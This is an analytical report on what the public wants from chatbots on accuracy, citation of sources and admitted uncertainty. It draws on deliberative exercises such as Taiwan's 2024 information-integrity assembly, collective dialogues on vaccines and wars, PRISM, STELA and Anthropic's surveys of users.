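| | Vaccines | prefer medical journals to drug companies when they contradict each other | 77% |
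| | Vaccines | refer people to local medical resources | 77% |
| | Medical | base first aid for minor ailments on trustworthy medical sources | 75% |
| | Vaccines | use trusted, accredited sources in a set order | 73% |
| | Vaccines | answer related health questions from trusted sources | 68% |
| | Medical | give urgent treatment instructions only if public health authorities have approved them | 65% |
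| | Medical | use medical sources in a set order | 64% |
| Admit limits and avoid deception | Vaccines | always suggest consulting a medical professional | 94% |
| | Wars | not produce material that imitates credible news, evidence or leaders' statements | 91% |
| | Medical | always say that it is not a doctor and can make mistakes | 81% |
| Handle disputed or uncertain evidence | Wars | prefer verified facts to opinion, and point out conflicts in the evidence, with links | 86% |
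| | Wars | say how recent its information is and whether anyone has verified it | 86% |
| | Vaccines | discuss safety objectively, with data from trusted sources | 86% |
| | Wars | present varying viewpoints with quotes and links, without taking sides | 84% |
| | Wars | give context for controversial accounts of past conflicts, with links to alternative perspectives | 77% |
| | Vaccines | where there is no medical consensus, offer a range of evidence without a definitive answer | 64% |

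The vaccine rules also include an admission that the AI is not human and cannot reliably give personal medical advice.

People supported the use of sources in general more than any particular way of choosing them. Links to the sources of vaccine information had 92% support, while a set order of medical sources had 73%, and only 64% in the vote on medical advice. Low figures are hard to interpret, however, because nearly all of these rules combine several demands. The medical rule about links had 63% support, but it also barred the AI from giving a diagnosis or treatment advice, and its opponents may have disliked only that part.

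The rules on uncertainty call for different kinds of candour. A general disclaimer that the AI always gives, saying it can make mistakes, has the same weakness as rule 73 of the public constitution. Saying that a particular report from a war zone is unverified is more useful, because the user then knows which claim to doubt. None of the rules told the AI to state how confident it was in its answer.

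Most of the rules on links would also allow a link to a reputable page that doesn't support the answer, such as the Tagesschau page Perplexity cited. Participants may well have assumed that the linked page would support the answer, but none of them wrote that.

GPT-4 probably contributed to the emphasis on sources. Konya and colleagues gave it two examples of good rules to imitate, and the first was that the AI should make its information "accurate, well-sourced, and contextually appropriate". In one case GPT-4 drafted a rule that the AI should link to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies. The participant's answer that the software selected as the best justification for this rule supported using information from reputable medical sources but mentioned neither links nor studies. Other participants did ask for links in their own words, so GPT-4 didn't invent the demand, but its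 wording could be more specific than theirs.

The 1,000 voters were also more excited about AI than Americans in general, and they read the most popular arguments for and against the rules before voting. The general public might therefore support the rules less strongly.

### Who counts as an authority?

Doctors, rather than the public, ranked the medical sources. GPT-4's first draft on medical advice referred only to "trusted sources", without defining them. The doctors who reviewed it wanted medical societies' guidelines first, then meta-analyses (which pool the results of many studies), single randomised trials, observational studies and, finally, doctors' opinions.

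Doctors' opinions are therefore at the bottom of the list, even though 94% supported the advice to consult a medical professional. These results are compatible because a doctor who can examine a patient knows things that no guideline contains, but one doctor's opinion is poor evidence about whether a drug works in general. Still, some voters may have trusted their own doctor more than a medical society, which would be an ordinary reason to reject the ranking.

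The public's own answers more often named institutions. In the vaccine dialogue, one participant wanted the AI to rely heavily on the WHO and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. Another wanted only information from the American Medical Association (AMA), the doctors' professional body. An estimated 55% agreed with each answer, which suggests that many people would accept either authority without having thought about what to do if the two disagreed. Support for the AMA answer was 62% among people aged 55 or over and 46% among the youngest group. Support for the CDC and WHO answer was 61% among religious participants and 49% among the rest.

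The final vaccine rules refer to types of evidence and name none of these bodies. This is sensible, since a meta-analysis doesn't become better or worse when an agency changes its leadership. But the rules rank guidelines first, and medical societies can issue guidelines that contradict one another. When they do, the ranking doesn't settle which society the AI should believe, so somebody has to decide.

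The rules on wars name Reuters and the Associated Press as trusted sources, and 78% supported this. They also require the AI to avoid politically affiliated sources, which is hard to apply when the source is a government at war. Another rule in the same set requires links to state resources for legal context.

### A consensus or all sides?

Sixty-four percent supported a rule that the AI should offer evidence from different perspectives, without a definitive answer, when there is no medical consensus. Support was much higher, at 84%, for presenting varying viewpoints on wars. Some opponents of the medical rule may have wanted a clear answer, and others may have wanted the AI to avoid the subject, as one popular answer in the vaccine dialogue had suggested. Others may have disliked the restriction to peer-reviewed journals, which excludes many of the people who object to vaccines. We can't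 tell from the vote which objection was most common.

The rule is firmer for vaccines that regulators have approved. The AI should explain how vaccines that reach the public have met standards of safety and efficacy, and 83% agreed with this. Under these rules, the AI gives the established view on some questions and a range of views on others, which seems reasonable. But none of them specifies who decides whether a consensus exists. In the dialogue, the prompt told participants that there was none. A chatbot has to work this out itself, and a user who distrusts medical societies won't accept their word.

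The process was also likely to miss disagreements of this kind. To choose the answers that GPT-4 would turn into rules, Konya and colleagues scored each answer by its support in the demographic group that liked it least. An answer that Democrats loved and Republicans disliked was unlikely to be chosen. This filter partly explains the high support for the final rules. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their process doesn't directly handle cases where a decision is necessary but no consensus exists.

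Even with the filter, the vaccine rules had 87% support among Democrats and 72% among Republicans, the widest party gap of the three topics. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* argues that because of polarisation, no expert-led process will produce a definition of politically unbiased AI that all sides accept, and it recommends democratic processes instead. The dialogues offer some support for this, since a large majority of Republicans accepted rules on a divisive subject. But experts had shaped those rules too, and most voters accepted even the order of sources that came from doctors.

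One way to avoid the dispute is to let users judge the sources themselves. On wars and conflicts, 86% wanted the AI to point out conflicting evidence and link to both sides. Someone who trusts the WHO and someone who trusts only their own government could both use such an answer, if they had time to read the links. The chatbot would still have to choose which sources to include and which to put first.

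## What did Taiwan's assembly on information integrity decide, and how did scams come into it?

Taiwan's government asked the public which sources AI should use. It held workshops on AI in 2023, then a deliberative poll in March 2024 on information integrity, which means that people can get accurate, trustworthy and reliable information. Participants strongly supported two proposals about sources. But Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, has since described the poll mainly as a response to scams, and the anti-fraud law that Tang credits to it covers advertisements, not chatbots' answers.

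### Volunteers in Taipei and Tainan

By 1 August 2023, 403 people had cast 8,591 votes in a Polis conversation about generative AI, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*. Of the 145 people who voted on the statement that "the referenced sources of AI-generated content should be appropriately labeled", 95% agreed. That is high even for Polis, though these voters tended to agree with statements in general. More of them agreed than disagreed with each of the ten statements the ministry listed as divisive.

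People who voted for labelled sources may have been thinking of artists' rights as much as of checking facts. Some of the other statements were about copyright, and the workshops that followed opened with a short play in which an office worker enters AI-generated images in a photo competition without crediting the people whose work they contain.

Ninety-five people took part in the workshops, which were held in Taipei in August and Tainan in September. More than 60% came from digital technology or design, and about 40% were aged 18 to 29. Most had volunteered after contributing to the Ideathon, a ministry programme that collected ideas about AI. The ministry acknowledges that participants came from specific groups, so their views can't be taken to represent the population's. Most of the discussion groups thought traceability was necessary. Participants in one workshop also considered assessing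 accuracy across several sources a critical skill for the next generation, which leaves part of the checking to the user.

The results were used in a language model, as in the American experiment with Anthropic. Tang told British officials and consultants in May 2024 that the ministry had used them to write a constitution for TAIDE, Taiwan's own model. The transcript is on SayIt, an online archive of Tang's meetings.

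### Recruitment by text message

To recruit a more representative group for the assembly on information integrity, the ministry sent 200,000 text messages to random mobile numbers. The messages came from 111, the government's official short number, which recipients can recognise as genuine. Tang says about 170,000 arrived. The ministry received 1,760 valid replies, about 1% of the messages delivered. Researchers at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University then selected a group that matched the population by gender, age and region.

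On the afternoon of 23 March 2024, 447 people met in 44 groups of about ten on Stanford University's video platform, where software moderated the discussions. Twelve groups were made up of people who worked in the digital industry. The event followed the usual steps of a deliberative poll, with surveys before and after, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*. Participants watched two videos of about four and a half minutes each, and each group chose two questions for a panel of experts.

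The organisers set four questions about large platforms that offer AI services. One was whether the platforms should regulate themselves more or the government should supervise them more. The other three were how the platforms should use AI to help people analyse threats to information integrity, to help users maintain it, and to raise its standards.

The participants were unusually well educated, although Tang called them statistically representative. About 88% had at least a college degree, including 35% with a postgraduate degree. The organisers had planned for roughly half to need a computer or the internet at work, in line with 53.6% of Taiwan's workforce, but the actual share was 92.7%. They weighted the results by gender, age and region, and the ministry mentions no weighting by education. The imbalance in education matters for the votes on sources because university-educated people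 may well be more willing than others to trust recognised authorities.

The ministry's report also gives the number of participants as 447 in some places and 436 in others. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) explains that 447 people attended and 436 of them completed both surveys. The ministry counts 233 men and 213 women, which makes 446, but its percentages fit 223 men, so 233 is probably a typing error. Its mention of about 50 digital professionals in five groups seems to be left over from the original plan. These errors don't change the votes much, but Tang and the ministry often give the number of people behind the votes as 450, which is too high.

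### The votes

Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10, and the ministry counted ratings of 6 or more as support. These are the 17 proposals for which it published results:

| Subject | Proposal | Support after deliberation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers and AI tests | Platforms' generative AI should use diverse sources | 90.1% | −2.7 |
| | Its main source should be internationally accredited information | 83.7% | −2.9 |
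| | The state's AI tests should cover information integrity | 87.9% | Not given |
| Control of AI systems | Authorities should suspend AI systems that violate information integrity standards until someone has reviewed and corrected them | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| | Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 55.6% | −27.5 |
| AI-generated content | Platforms should make users label or watermark it | 89.7% | −2.5 |
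| | Platforms should use new technology to detect it | 89% | +2.6 |
| | Platforms should label the posts they detect | 88.4% | −4.4 |
| Misinformation | Platforms should suspend users who seriously violate the standards, until review and correction | 86.9% | −4.9 |
| | Platforms should teach users in their feeds to identify sources and AI content | 82.7% | −9.3 |
| | Platforms should send corrections to users who have seen misinformation | 82.1% | −6.7 |
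| | Platforms should make it easy to report content and to appeal | 81.9% | −8.4 |
| | An independent citizens' group should oversee fact-checking | 79.4% | −4.3 |
| | Platforms should offer training to users who often see misinformation | 75.0% | Not given |
| Responsibility | The government should bear primary responsibility | 86.2% | −1.0 |
| | The government should impose substantial fines on platforms that harm information integrity through AI | 85.5% | −4.4 |
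| | Platforms should bear primary responsibility | 85.3% | −3.2 |

The demand for diverse sources had the highest support, slightly ahead of labels on AI-generated content. But the ministry's English report leaves some doubt about what people approved, because AI should "utilize" diverse sources in the list of votes but "cite" them in the summary. A chatbot could use many sources without showing them to the user, so only the second wording is a demand for citations.

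The proposal on accredited information has a similar problem. In its summary, the ministry says participants wanted the AI to prioritize peer-reviewed science or mainstream news, which is a different standard from international accreditation. Both resemble options from Meta's forum five months earlier, which a ministry representative had observed.

At least 74% of participants must have supported both proposals on sources. The proposals are partly compatible, since a chatbot can rely mainly on recognised bodies and still consult others. The votes on responsibility are harder to reconcile, because at least 71% agreed both that platforms should bear primary responsibility and that the government should. The assembly had set out to compare these two options, but the survey let people choose both.

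None of the 17 proposals was about admitted uncertainty, so participants did not vote on whether a chatbot should state its confidence, say that it doesn't know or correct itself. Because the organisers wrote the proposals, we can infer little from this omission about what people wanted.

The groups' questions to the experts are closer to people's own concerns. The ministry sorted them into ten themes. None of these was about admitting uncertainty either, though little on the agenda would have prompted people to raise it. Several themes were about penalties and enforcement. Participants also asked how the government would judge whether AI-generated content was true, and how it could stay neutral without suppressing free speech. These are good questions about any rule that requires AI to be accurate, and the votes did not resolve them.

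### What discussion changed

Support fell on 14 of the 17 proposals, usually by less than seven points. The share in favour rose only for detecting AI-generated content. The average rating for adding information integrity to the state's tests also rose, from 8.14 to 8.19. The ministry concludes that people became more cautious and less extreme.

That may be true, but most of the changes are small enough to have other explanations. If a fifth of the 436 people had moved into or out of support for a proposal, a net change of up to about four points could easily be chance. Several proposals also started above 90%, where there is much more room to fall than to rise. The ministry describes no control group, so we don't know how the answers would have changed if people had just taken the survey twice. In Meta's forum, some ratings moved noticeably among people who had not joined the discussions.

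None of this can plausibly explain the vote on algorithms. Before the discussions, 83.1% wanted platforms to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data, but afterwards only 55.6% did. The drop is almost as large as the one in support for disclosing lobbying at the London deliberative poll. The people who stopped supporting disclosure did not necessarily oppose it, because anyone who moved from 6 to a neutral 5 no longer counted as a supporter.

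The ministry does not explain the fall. Participants may have decided that disclosure would help scammers and propagandists evade detection, that it would expose trade secrets, or that few users could make sense of an algorithm. They evidently supported algorithmic transparency less firmly than the first survey suggested. In that survey, it was about as popular as citizens' oversight of fact-checking, which later lost only about four points.

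Support for diverse sources barely fell over the same afternoon, which is some evidence that the demand is more than a reflex. But this proposal was also easier to keep supporting. Disclosing algorithms has obvious drawbacks, while it is hard to think of a strong argument against diverse sources unless people have to wait longer for the answer or pay for it. The assembly did not ask participants to accept a delay or a charge.

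### One assembly with two descriptions

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* lists false information, deepfakes and forged media among the problems the assembly's participants discussed, and none of the 17 proposals mentions scams or advertisements. But Tang later said that Taiwan had convened an alignment assembly in 2024 to respond to harm from "scammer and fraudulent ads online".

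There was only one assembly. When Tang described it as being about scams, Tang also mentioned 200,000 text messages and 447 people at tables of ten, which are the figures for 23 March. On another occasion, Tang used the assembly as an example and said its subject was information integrity. The ministry's website lists no separate assembly on scams.

The connection Tang draws between the assembly and scams has a basis in records from the time. On 27 March 2024, four days after the assembly, Tang told Stanford students that participants favoured digital signatures and more oversight where people use advertisements or other paid means to gain influence, according to a transcript on SayIt (2024). The ministry's first summary, *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly*, also lists a wish for platforms to prevent the spread of "false and fraudulent information". In May, Tang said that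 deepfake fraud had been one of the main harms people raised in the previous year's Ideathon.

So the organisers were probably thinking about scams, and participants may well have discussed them. Tang's later account still simplifies what happened. In it, people contributed ideas, and an idea rose to the top only if its author convinced the nine others at the table. But the proposals that participants rated came from the organisers. The groups' own contribution to the plenary session was their questions for the experts.

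### What the anti-fraud law requires

The Cabinet approved a fraud prevention bill on 9 May 2024, less than seven weeks after the assembly, as Taipei Times (2024) reported. The legislature passed it on 12 July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Anti-fraud act clears legislative floor* (2024). The law, now called the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, places duties on banks, telecoms companies and online shops as well as platforms. Its rules for platforms cover paid advertisements. In September 2024 the ministry applied these rules to the companies behind Google, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, LINE and TikTok.

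Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* sets out the platforms' duties. The main ones appear below with the votes from the assembly that come closest to them:

| Duty of the platform | Closest vote at the assembly |
|---|---|
| Make sure that an advertisement discloses any likeness of a person made with AI | Labels or watermarks on AI-generated content, 89.7% |
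| Suspend the account behind a suspected scam for a reasonable time | Suspension of users who seriously violate the standards, 86.9% |
| Pay fines of NT$200,000 to NT$10 million for violations | Substantial fines on platforms, 85.5% |
| Verify and disclose who placed an advertisement and who paid for it | None |
| Remove or block a suspected scam within 24 hours of learning of it | None |
| Share liability for victims' losses after failing to act | None |
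| Publish a yearly report on removed advertisements and suspended accounts | None |

In serious cases, the government can also restrict a platform's traffic or access to it. Meta received the first fine in May 2025, for two Facebook advertisements that did not disclose who had placed and paid for them. Winkler Partners gives the total as NT$1 million. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' English announcement gives NT$50,000 for each advertisement, which is below the legal minimum and probably missing a zero.

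### How much of the law came from the assembly?

Tang has said of the assembly, "We translated those ideas into law," referring to both this act and the Digital Signature Act of May 2024. Tang has also described presenting the legislature with a comprehensive set of measures when no party had a majority. Tang told the British visitors that the draft included the assembly's three major suggestions, and that officials had read the output from Stanford's platform while drafting it. The speed of the process and the overlap on labels, suspensions and fines make it believable that the assembly had some influence.

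But much of the law had other origins. Taiwan had already raised the maximum sentence for fraud with deepfakes to seven years in May 2023, as Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan amends criminal law to curb fraud using deepfakes* (2023) reported. The 24-hour deadline also existed before the act. Chung and Chung's *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts* describes the same deadline for investment scams under a securities law, with a fine of NT$120,000 for each violation. A transcript from PDIS, the government innovation office that Tang helped to build, mentions a recent amendment that made platforms liable for victims' losses if the platforms ignored a warning. The transcript was online by 18 May 2024, two months before the new act passed.

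The bill on digital signatures was also under way before the assembly. A transcript on archive.tw (2024) shows that by 27 March, the ministry and the political parties already had rival versions with different time limits. They are unlikely to have drafted all of these in the four days after the assembly.

Tang's own explanation suggests that the assembly had a more modest role. Tang told the British visitors that legislators knew all about deepfake fraud because they were celebrities themselves and scammers impersonated them, so more detail from the public would not have made the process more legitimate. Legislators did want to know whether people trusted the ministry with more power over companies such as Facebook. The assembly showed them that support for government responsibility, fines and suspensions was around 85%, and that trust in the ministry had risen by about nine points to 68%.

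The assembly therefore probably helped a bill that already had strong support, and may have strengthened a few provisions, especially the one on labelling AI-generated likenesses. The ministry is more cautious than Tang, writing in its report that the results "correspond to" the draft law, which doesn't imply that they caused it.

Tang says that impersonation scam advertisements fell by more than 94% within a year of the act taking effect. Even if the act caused the whole fall, the figure is little evidence of how much the assembly contributed, and it covers only one kind of scam. The Ministry of Digital Affairs said more recently that it wants platforms to warn users about risky private messages, friend requests and links, so it evidently doesn't regard the problem as solved.

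These duties don't apply to a chatbot's answers. The act doesn't prohibit a model from inventing a court case or citing a page that doesn't support its claim, unless the falsehood ends up in a fraudulent advertisement. The assembly's most popular proposal, on diverse sources, had to take effect by some means other than the act.

### What the companies offered

Tang discussed the results with representatives of Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI at a meeting on 17 April 2024. The full transcript is in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*. Tang presented three expectations: that companies clearly mark interactions with generative AI and cite sources, suspend users who persistently post deceptive content, and label AI-generated media with watermarks or similar signs. Tang described the vote on diverse sources as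 a strong preference for seeing citations, which settled the ambiguity between "utilize" and "cite" without asking the participants.

The companies talked at length about watermarks but said little about citations. Google's Anita Chen mentioned Gemini's double-check feature, which Tang accepted as a response on citations, though it only searches for matching pages after Gemini has answered. Teddy Lee of OpenAI said ChatGPT could look up current news and link to it. OpenAI had also manually chosen an official website for the model to recommend on a few sensitive subjects, such as where to vote in the United States.

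Tang objected that linking to a source was not the same as checking the model's output against sources. Tang raised this problem of citation support a year and a half before the EBU's journalists published their examples. Lee described the links again but did not offer such a check.

Microsoft came closest to promising that its AI systems would admit uncertainty. In a written reply, it committed to making sure that its systems' "capabilities and limitations are communicated clearly". A general disclaimer under the chat window could be enough to meet that commitment.

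Tang also asked the companies to let the state test their models shortly before release. The Ministry of Digital Affairs announced afterwards that all four had a positive attitude and that Meta and OpenAI had given preliminary agreement. Their responses in the conversation were more mixed. Anita Chen warned that submitting models could conflict with privacy, security and trade secrets, and said Google preferred to provide documentation. Anita Chen agreed to ask her colleagues after Tang clarified that the testers only needed to send prompts and read the replies. Microsoft's Emma Liao declined to comment because Microsoft only licensed its model. Lee suggested an arrangement like OpenAI's existing programme for outside researchers, and Meta's Max Chen pointed out that anyone could download and test its open models.

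### What the state tests

The tests belong to the AI Product and System Evaluation Center (AI Evaluation Center), which the ministry had set up on 6 December 2023. Tang listed ten properties it would examine, including accuracy, reliability, transparency and accountability. The public assemblies were supposed to help define these words. Tang argued that researchers and other people might mean different things by "accurate", so a group of citizens could act as a kind of jury.

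At the meeting in April, Tang used translation as an example of accuracy. A model asked to translate a sentence about potatoes into Taiwanese Mandarin should use the word common in Taiwan, not the one common in China. This is a sensible test of whether a model suits local users, but it is far from what most people mean when they ask AI to be accurate, and a model that passes it could still invent quotations.

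The center's published work has kept this local emphasis. On 6 May 2026 it released an evaluation with an overall ranking of language models and a separate score for "Taiwan values". Wang reports in *APMIC's Traditional Chinese model ACE-1 ranks in global top 5* that APMIC's model ACE-1 came first on values and in the top five overall. In a speech reported by Taiwan News, the digital affairs minister, Lin Yi-ching, said the center had assessed 163 models for comprehension of traditional Chinese, understanding of Taiwanese society and alignment with Taiwan's values.

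The three criteria do not include information integrity, which 87.9% had wanted in these tests. The questions about Taiwanese society presumably detect some false statements, but none of the criteria, as Lin described them, covers whether a model's sources support its answers or whether it admits when it doesn't know. The score for values measures something different. Lin said that sovereign AI partly meant that a model could reflect a country's perspective, while the participants in 2024 had wanted chatbots to rely mainly on internationally accredited information. A model could do well by one of these standards and badly by the other, for example on Taiwan's legal status.

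### Assemblies since 2024

Tang told the companies that the ministry aimed to hold at least two such assemblies a year. Tang left office in May 2024, and it is hard to establish how many have followed. In a later talk, Tang said that the ministry had also held one on the public sector's use of AI, and that it now holds them "for every category of AI risk", with the people each kind of system harms. By the public-sector assembly, Tang may have meant the 2023 workshops, which had a table on government use of AI.

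The second would be a large expansion, but in June 2026 the English website of the Ministry of Digital Affairs still listed only the 2023 workshops and the 2024 assembly under "Alignment Assemblies". The ministry has a new reason to consult people about categories of risk. Under Taiwan's AI basic act, promulgated in January 2026, it is leading work on a framework for classifying AI risks and on verification tools, as Taipei Times (2026) reported in May.

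## How strong and how widespread is the demand?

Accuracy, sources and candour come up in most exercises that ask people how a chatbot should answer. They matter less, or disappear, when people are asked how society should handle AI, because people then talk about jobs, oversight and regulation. The demand is therefore widespread, but there is much less evidence of what people would give up for it.

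### Where it appears and where it doesn't

Some of the best evidence that people raise these demands unprompted comes from discussions of other topics. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes eight online focus groups that Google DeepMind held between December 2022 and March 2023. The 44 participants came from four groups with a history of marginalisation in the United States: women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians. They discussed short sample conversations with a chatbot. The researchers had picked conversations that might contain harmful speech, so participants had little reason to talk about evidence.

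All four communities wanted the chatbot to be factually accurate and to support its claims with reliable citations, data or links. One participant said of an unsupported answer, "you should be able to pull a statistic from the internet". Nearly all the communities wanted the chatbot to avoid sounding too certain about complex social and political topics. In one sample conversation, the chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years in the industry ruled out a scholarship. One participant would have preferred it to say that it couldn't tell and to refer the user somewhere better placed to judge.

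That conversation also contained a placeholder for a citation, which may have given some people the idea. Two researchers, not the participants, drafted the 38 final rules from their notes. They kept any rule that only one of them had spotted, so some may come from a single remark. By the researchers' count, rules about facts made up 11% of the set, compared with 2% to 8% in three sets written by AI developers. Rules about impartiality made up 21%.

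In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues surveyed 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries and then had them chat with 21 language models (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Participants wrote instructions for an AI in their own words, and factuality was one of the four main themes, along with professionalism, humanness and harmlessness. They also rated a fixed list of qualities, and 332 of them added others in a free-text box. Hallucinations and misinformation were among the more common additions, even though the list already included factuality. One person wrote "Does not make things up", and another "If it doesn't know an answer it says so".

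The UK's People's Panel on AI made no such request. In autumn 2023 its members, who came from across England, spent a week hearing from experts and following the UK's AI Safety Summit and related events. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) lists their seven recommendations, which include a global governing body for AI, more public awareness and training for workers. The most relevant recommendation here is for transparency "at all times". The panel's example was a kind of flight recorder for AI models, whose contents companies could share when something goes wrong. That would help investigators after a failure, but it wouldn't show a user the source of an answer.

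In 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project held seven rounds of its Global Dialogues with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. *How the World Lives with AI*, its summary of the results, groups them under usage, trust and perception, and mentions no demand for accuracy or sources. It reports that 44.5% of people felt more certain of their beliefs after using AI and 4.8% felt less certain, but these figures don't show whether the beliefs were true. A rule that required only accuracy wouldn't stop a chatbot from reinforcing false beliefs because, as the organisation points out, it can do so just by being agreeable, without stating anything false.

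The next table shows who raised each demand. "Organisers" means participants only judged wording or answers that the organisers supplied. A dash means the demand does not appear in the main published findings.

| Exercise | Accuracy | Sources | Admitted uncertainty | No invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STELA, 2022–23 | Participants | Participants | Participants | – |
| Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI, 2023 | Participants, as fact-checking | – | – | – |
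| Public constitution, 2023 | Mostly participants | Only a rule to send users to other sources | Organisers, at least for abstention | Only indirectly, as misinformation |
| Collective dialogues on medicine, vaccines and wars, 2023 | Participants, GPT-4 and experts | Participants, GPT-4 and experts | Participants, GPT-4 and experts | – |
| Meta's Community Forum, 2023 | Participants | Participants and organisers | – | – |
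| PRISM, 2023 | Participants and organisers | – | Participants | Participants |
| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | – | – | – | – |
| Taiwan's assembly, 2024 | Organisers, through state tests | Organisers | – | – |
| OpenAI's survey in 19 countries, 2025 | Organisers | Unclear | Organisers | – |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | – | – | – | – |

Accuracy appears in eight of the ten exercises, though often as a very general wish. Admitted uncertainty has much weaker support. STELA and PRISM are the only exercises in which participants clearly raised it themselves, and in PRISM we don't know how many did. The last column is nearly empty, but people who ask for true statements have already ruled out invented ones and may see no need to say so separately.

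The two exercises with no entries were mainly about AI's place in society. People who spend a week discussing who should govern AI have little reason to mention sources, so their silence is weak evidence that they don't want sources. It does suggest that sources are not the first thing people think of when they consider AI as a whole.

### What Claude users worry about

The largest set of open-ended answers comes from people who already use a chatbot. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes interviews with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages, held in one week in December 2025. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, and Claude also sorted the answers into categories.

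The interviewer asked whether AI could develop in ways contrary to the person's vision or values. These were the most common worries, along with three others that bear on how a chatbot answers:

| Worry | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Unreliability, such as hallucinations, inaccuracy and fake citations | 26.7% |
| Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
| Misinformation, such as deepfakes and propaganda | 13.6% |
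| Too many restrictions on AI | 11.7% |
| Sycophancy, or too much agreement with the user | 10.8% |

People raised 2.3 worries on average, so the table shows how common each worry was, not how much it mattered. Anthropic notes that unreliability often came up alongside other worries rather than as the main one. Concern about jobs and the economy was the strongest predictor of a person's overall feelings about AI.

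The distinction between unreliability and misinformation is also blurry. One answer Anthropic quotes under misinformation describes an assistant that "sounds sure but is often wrong" and so forces its users to check everything. That complaint is about calibration and has little to do with deepfakes or propaganda. An example under unreliability comes from a Brazilian employee who had to take photos to convince an AI that it was wrong. This person wanted the AI to admit a mistake, which is different from admitting doubt in advance.

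Anthropic also searched each full interview for benefits and harms that people discussed at any length. By this measure, 37% said unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, while 22% said AI helps them decide. In the four other pairs Anthropic compared, such as saving time and losing it, the benefit was more common than the harm.

Of the people who said unreliability impedes decisions, 79% had seen it happen, compared with 46% of those who worried that AI weakens people's thinking and about a fifth of those who worried about job displacement. Nearly half of the lawyers had encountered unreliability themselves, yet lawyers were also the most likely to say that AI had helped them make better decisions. So the complaint often comes from people who find AI useful and intend to keep using it.

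When the interviewer asked what people would want AI to do for them if they had a magic wand, the top categories were professional excellence, personal transformation and help with managing life. None of the nine categories was about accuracy. This is consistent with the worries, because few people open a chatbot wanting a true statement for its own sake. They want a contract reviewed or a symptom explained, and a false answer spoils that.

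The interviewees were volunteers who had found Claude useful enough to keep an account, and they were talking to Anthropic's own software. They might have been more polite about AI than other people, or more aware of its mistakes. The interview asked about their hopes first and then about threats to those hopes. Someone who had just described using AI for legal research would naturally think of an invented court case.

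### A different answer from the American public

At about the same time, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic. The results, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, put job loss first, followed by cognitive dependency, or people becoming unable to think for themselves. Misinformation came third. The two studies differ in almost every other respect:

| | Interviews | Survey |
|---|---|---|
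| People | Claude users in 159 countries | Americans aged 16 or over |
| Selection | Open to anyone with a Claude account | YouGov's online panel, weighted to match the population |
| Question | Open, with follow-up questions | A list of 20 possible harms |
| Counted as a worry | Anything that Claude identified as one | Anything the person was at least somewhat worried about |
| Jobs | 22.3% | 64% |
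| Weaker thinking or dependency | 16.3% | 56% |
| Misinformation | 13.6% | 52% |
| Unreliability | 26.7% | Not reported |

The three worries that appear in both studies were about three to four times as common in the survey as in the interviews. Americans may be more worried than Claude users elsewhere, but much of the difference probably arises because the survey gave people a list of worries. Ticking "misinformation" on a list is much easier than thinking of it during an interview, and the survey counted even mild concern.

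We therefore can't conclude that the public cares less about accuracy than Claude users do. Misinformation usually means falsehoods that people spread with AI's help, and Anthropic compares the fear of it to earlier worries about social media. A chatbot that gives one user the wrong dose of a medicine is a different problem. The harms listed in Anthropic's announcement, such as criminal use, surveillance and terrorism, don't include wrong answers from chatbots. People couldn't choose unreliability in the survey, so we don't know where it would have ranked.

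Experience with AI probably matters as well. The about 6% of Americans who used AI every day for both work and personal life were less worried than the general public about every harm on the list. Among people who didn't use AI at all, 70% worried about job loss, compared with 54% of those who used it at work every day. Someone who has never used a chatbot for work has had little chance to notice a made-up reference, but may have read a lot about layoffs.

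### Nobody is against accuracy

Hardly anyone would tell a pollster that they want a less accurate chatbot, so high approval for accuracy may not be evidence of strong demand.

PRISM asked participants to rate the importance of various qualities by moving a slider between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree", then converted their answers to a scale from 0 to 100. Factuality, helpfulness and fluency all averaged between 86 and 89. Since participants rated fluency about as highly as factuality, we can't learn much about their priorities from these ratings.

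Participants didn't rate everything highly, though. They gave an average of only 54 to the idea that an AI should reflect their own values, and they disagreed widely about it, so they were evidently willing to use the lower half of the slider. There is a real consensus that factuality matters, but the ratings don't show whether it matters more than other things nearly everyone wants.

The Collective Intelligence Project grouped the 136 statements from its 2023 ranking survey with OpenAI into 15 categories and compared their average scores. "Performance and truthfulness", with 12 statements, came fifth, behind oversight, public understanding, governance and misuse. The categories of oversight, public understanding and governance were about how to manage risks. Among the eleven categories that described a kind of risk, "Performance and truthfulness" came second, behind misuse.

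This is a respectable result for truthfulness, and more informative than near-universal approval. But it is imprecise, because the category covered general performance as well as truth, and small differences in wording seem to have mattered. A statement about AI "used to spread misinformation" came eighth, while one about AI "used for disinformation" came 35th. People may see an important difference between the two, but probably not enough to explain a gap of 27 places.

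In the Verasight poll from the same year, lack of bias narrowly beat accuracy as a priority for government AI. This also suggests that when people have to choose, accuracy is near the top but not always first.

### Who wrote the list?

A demand can also look popular because the organisers put it on the list. This applies to Taiwan's votes on sources and to the seed statement on abstention in Anthropic's experiment. This risk is a good reason to give more weight to what people say in their own words.

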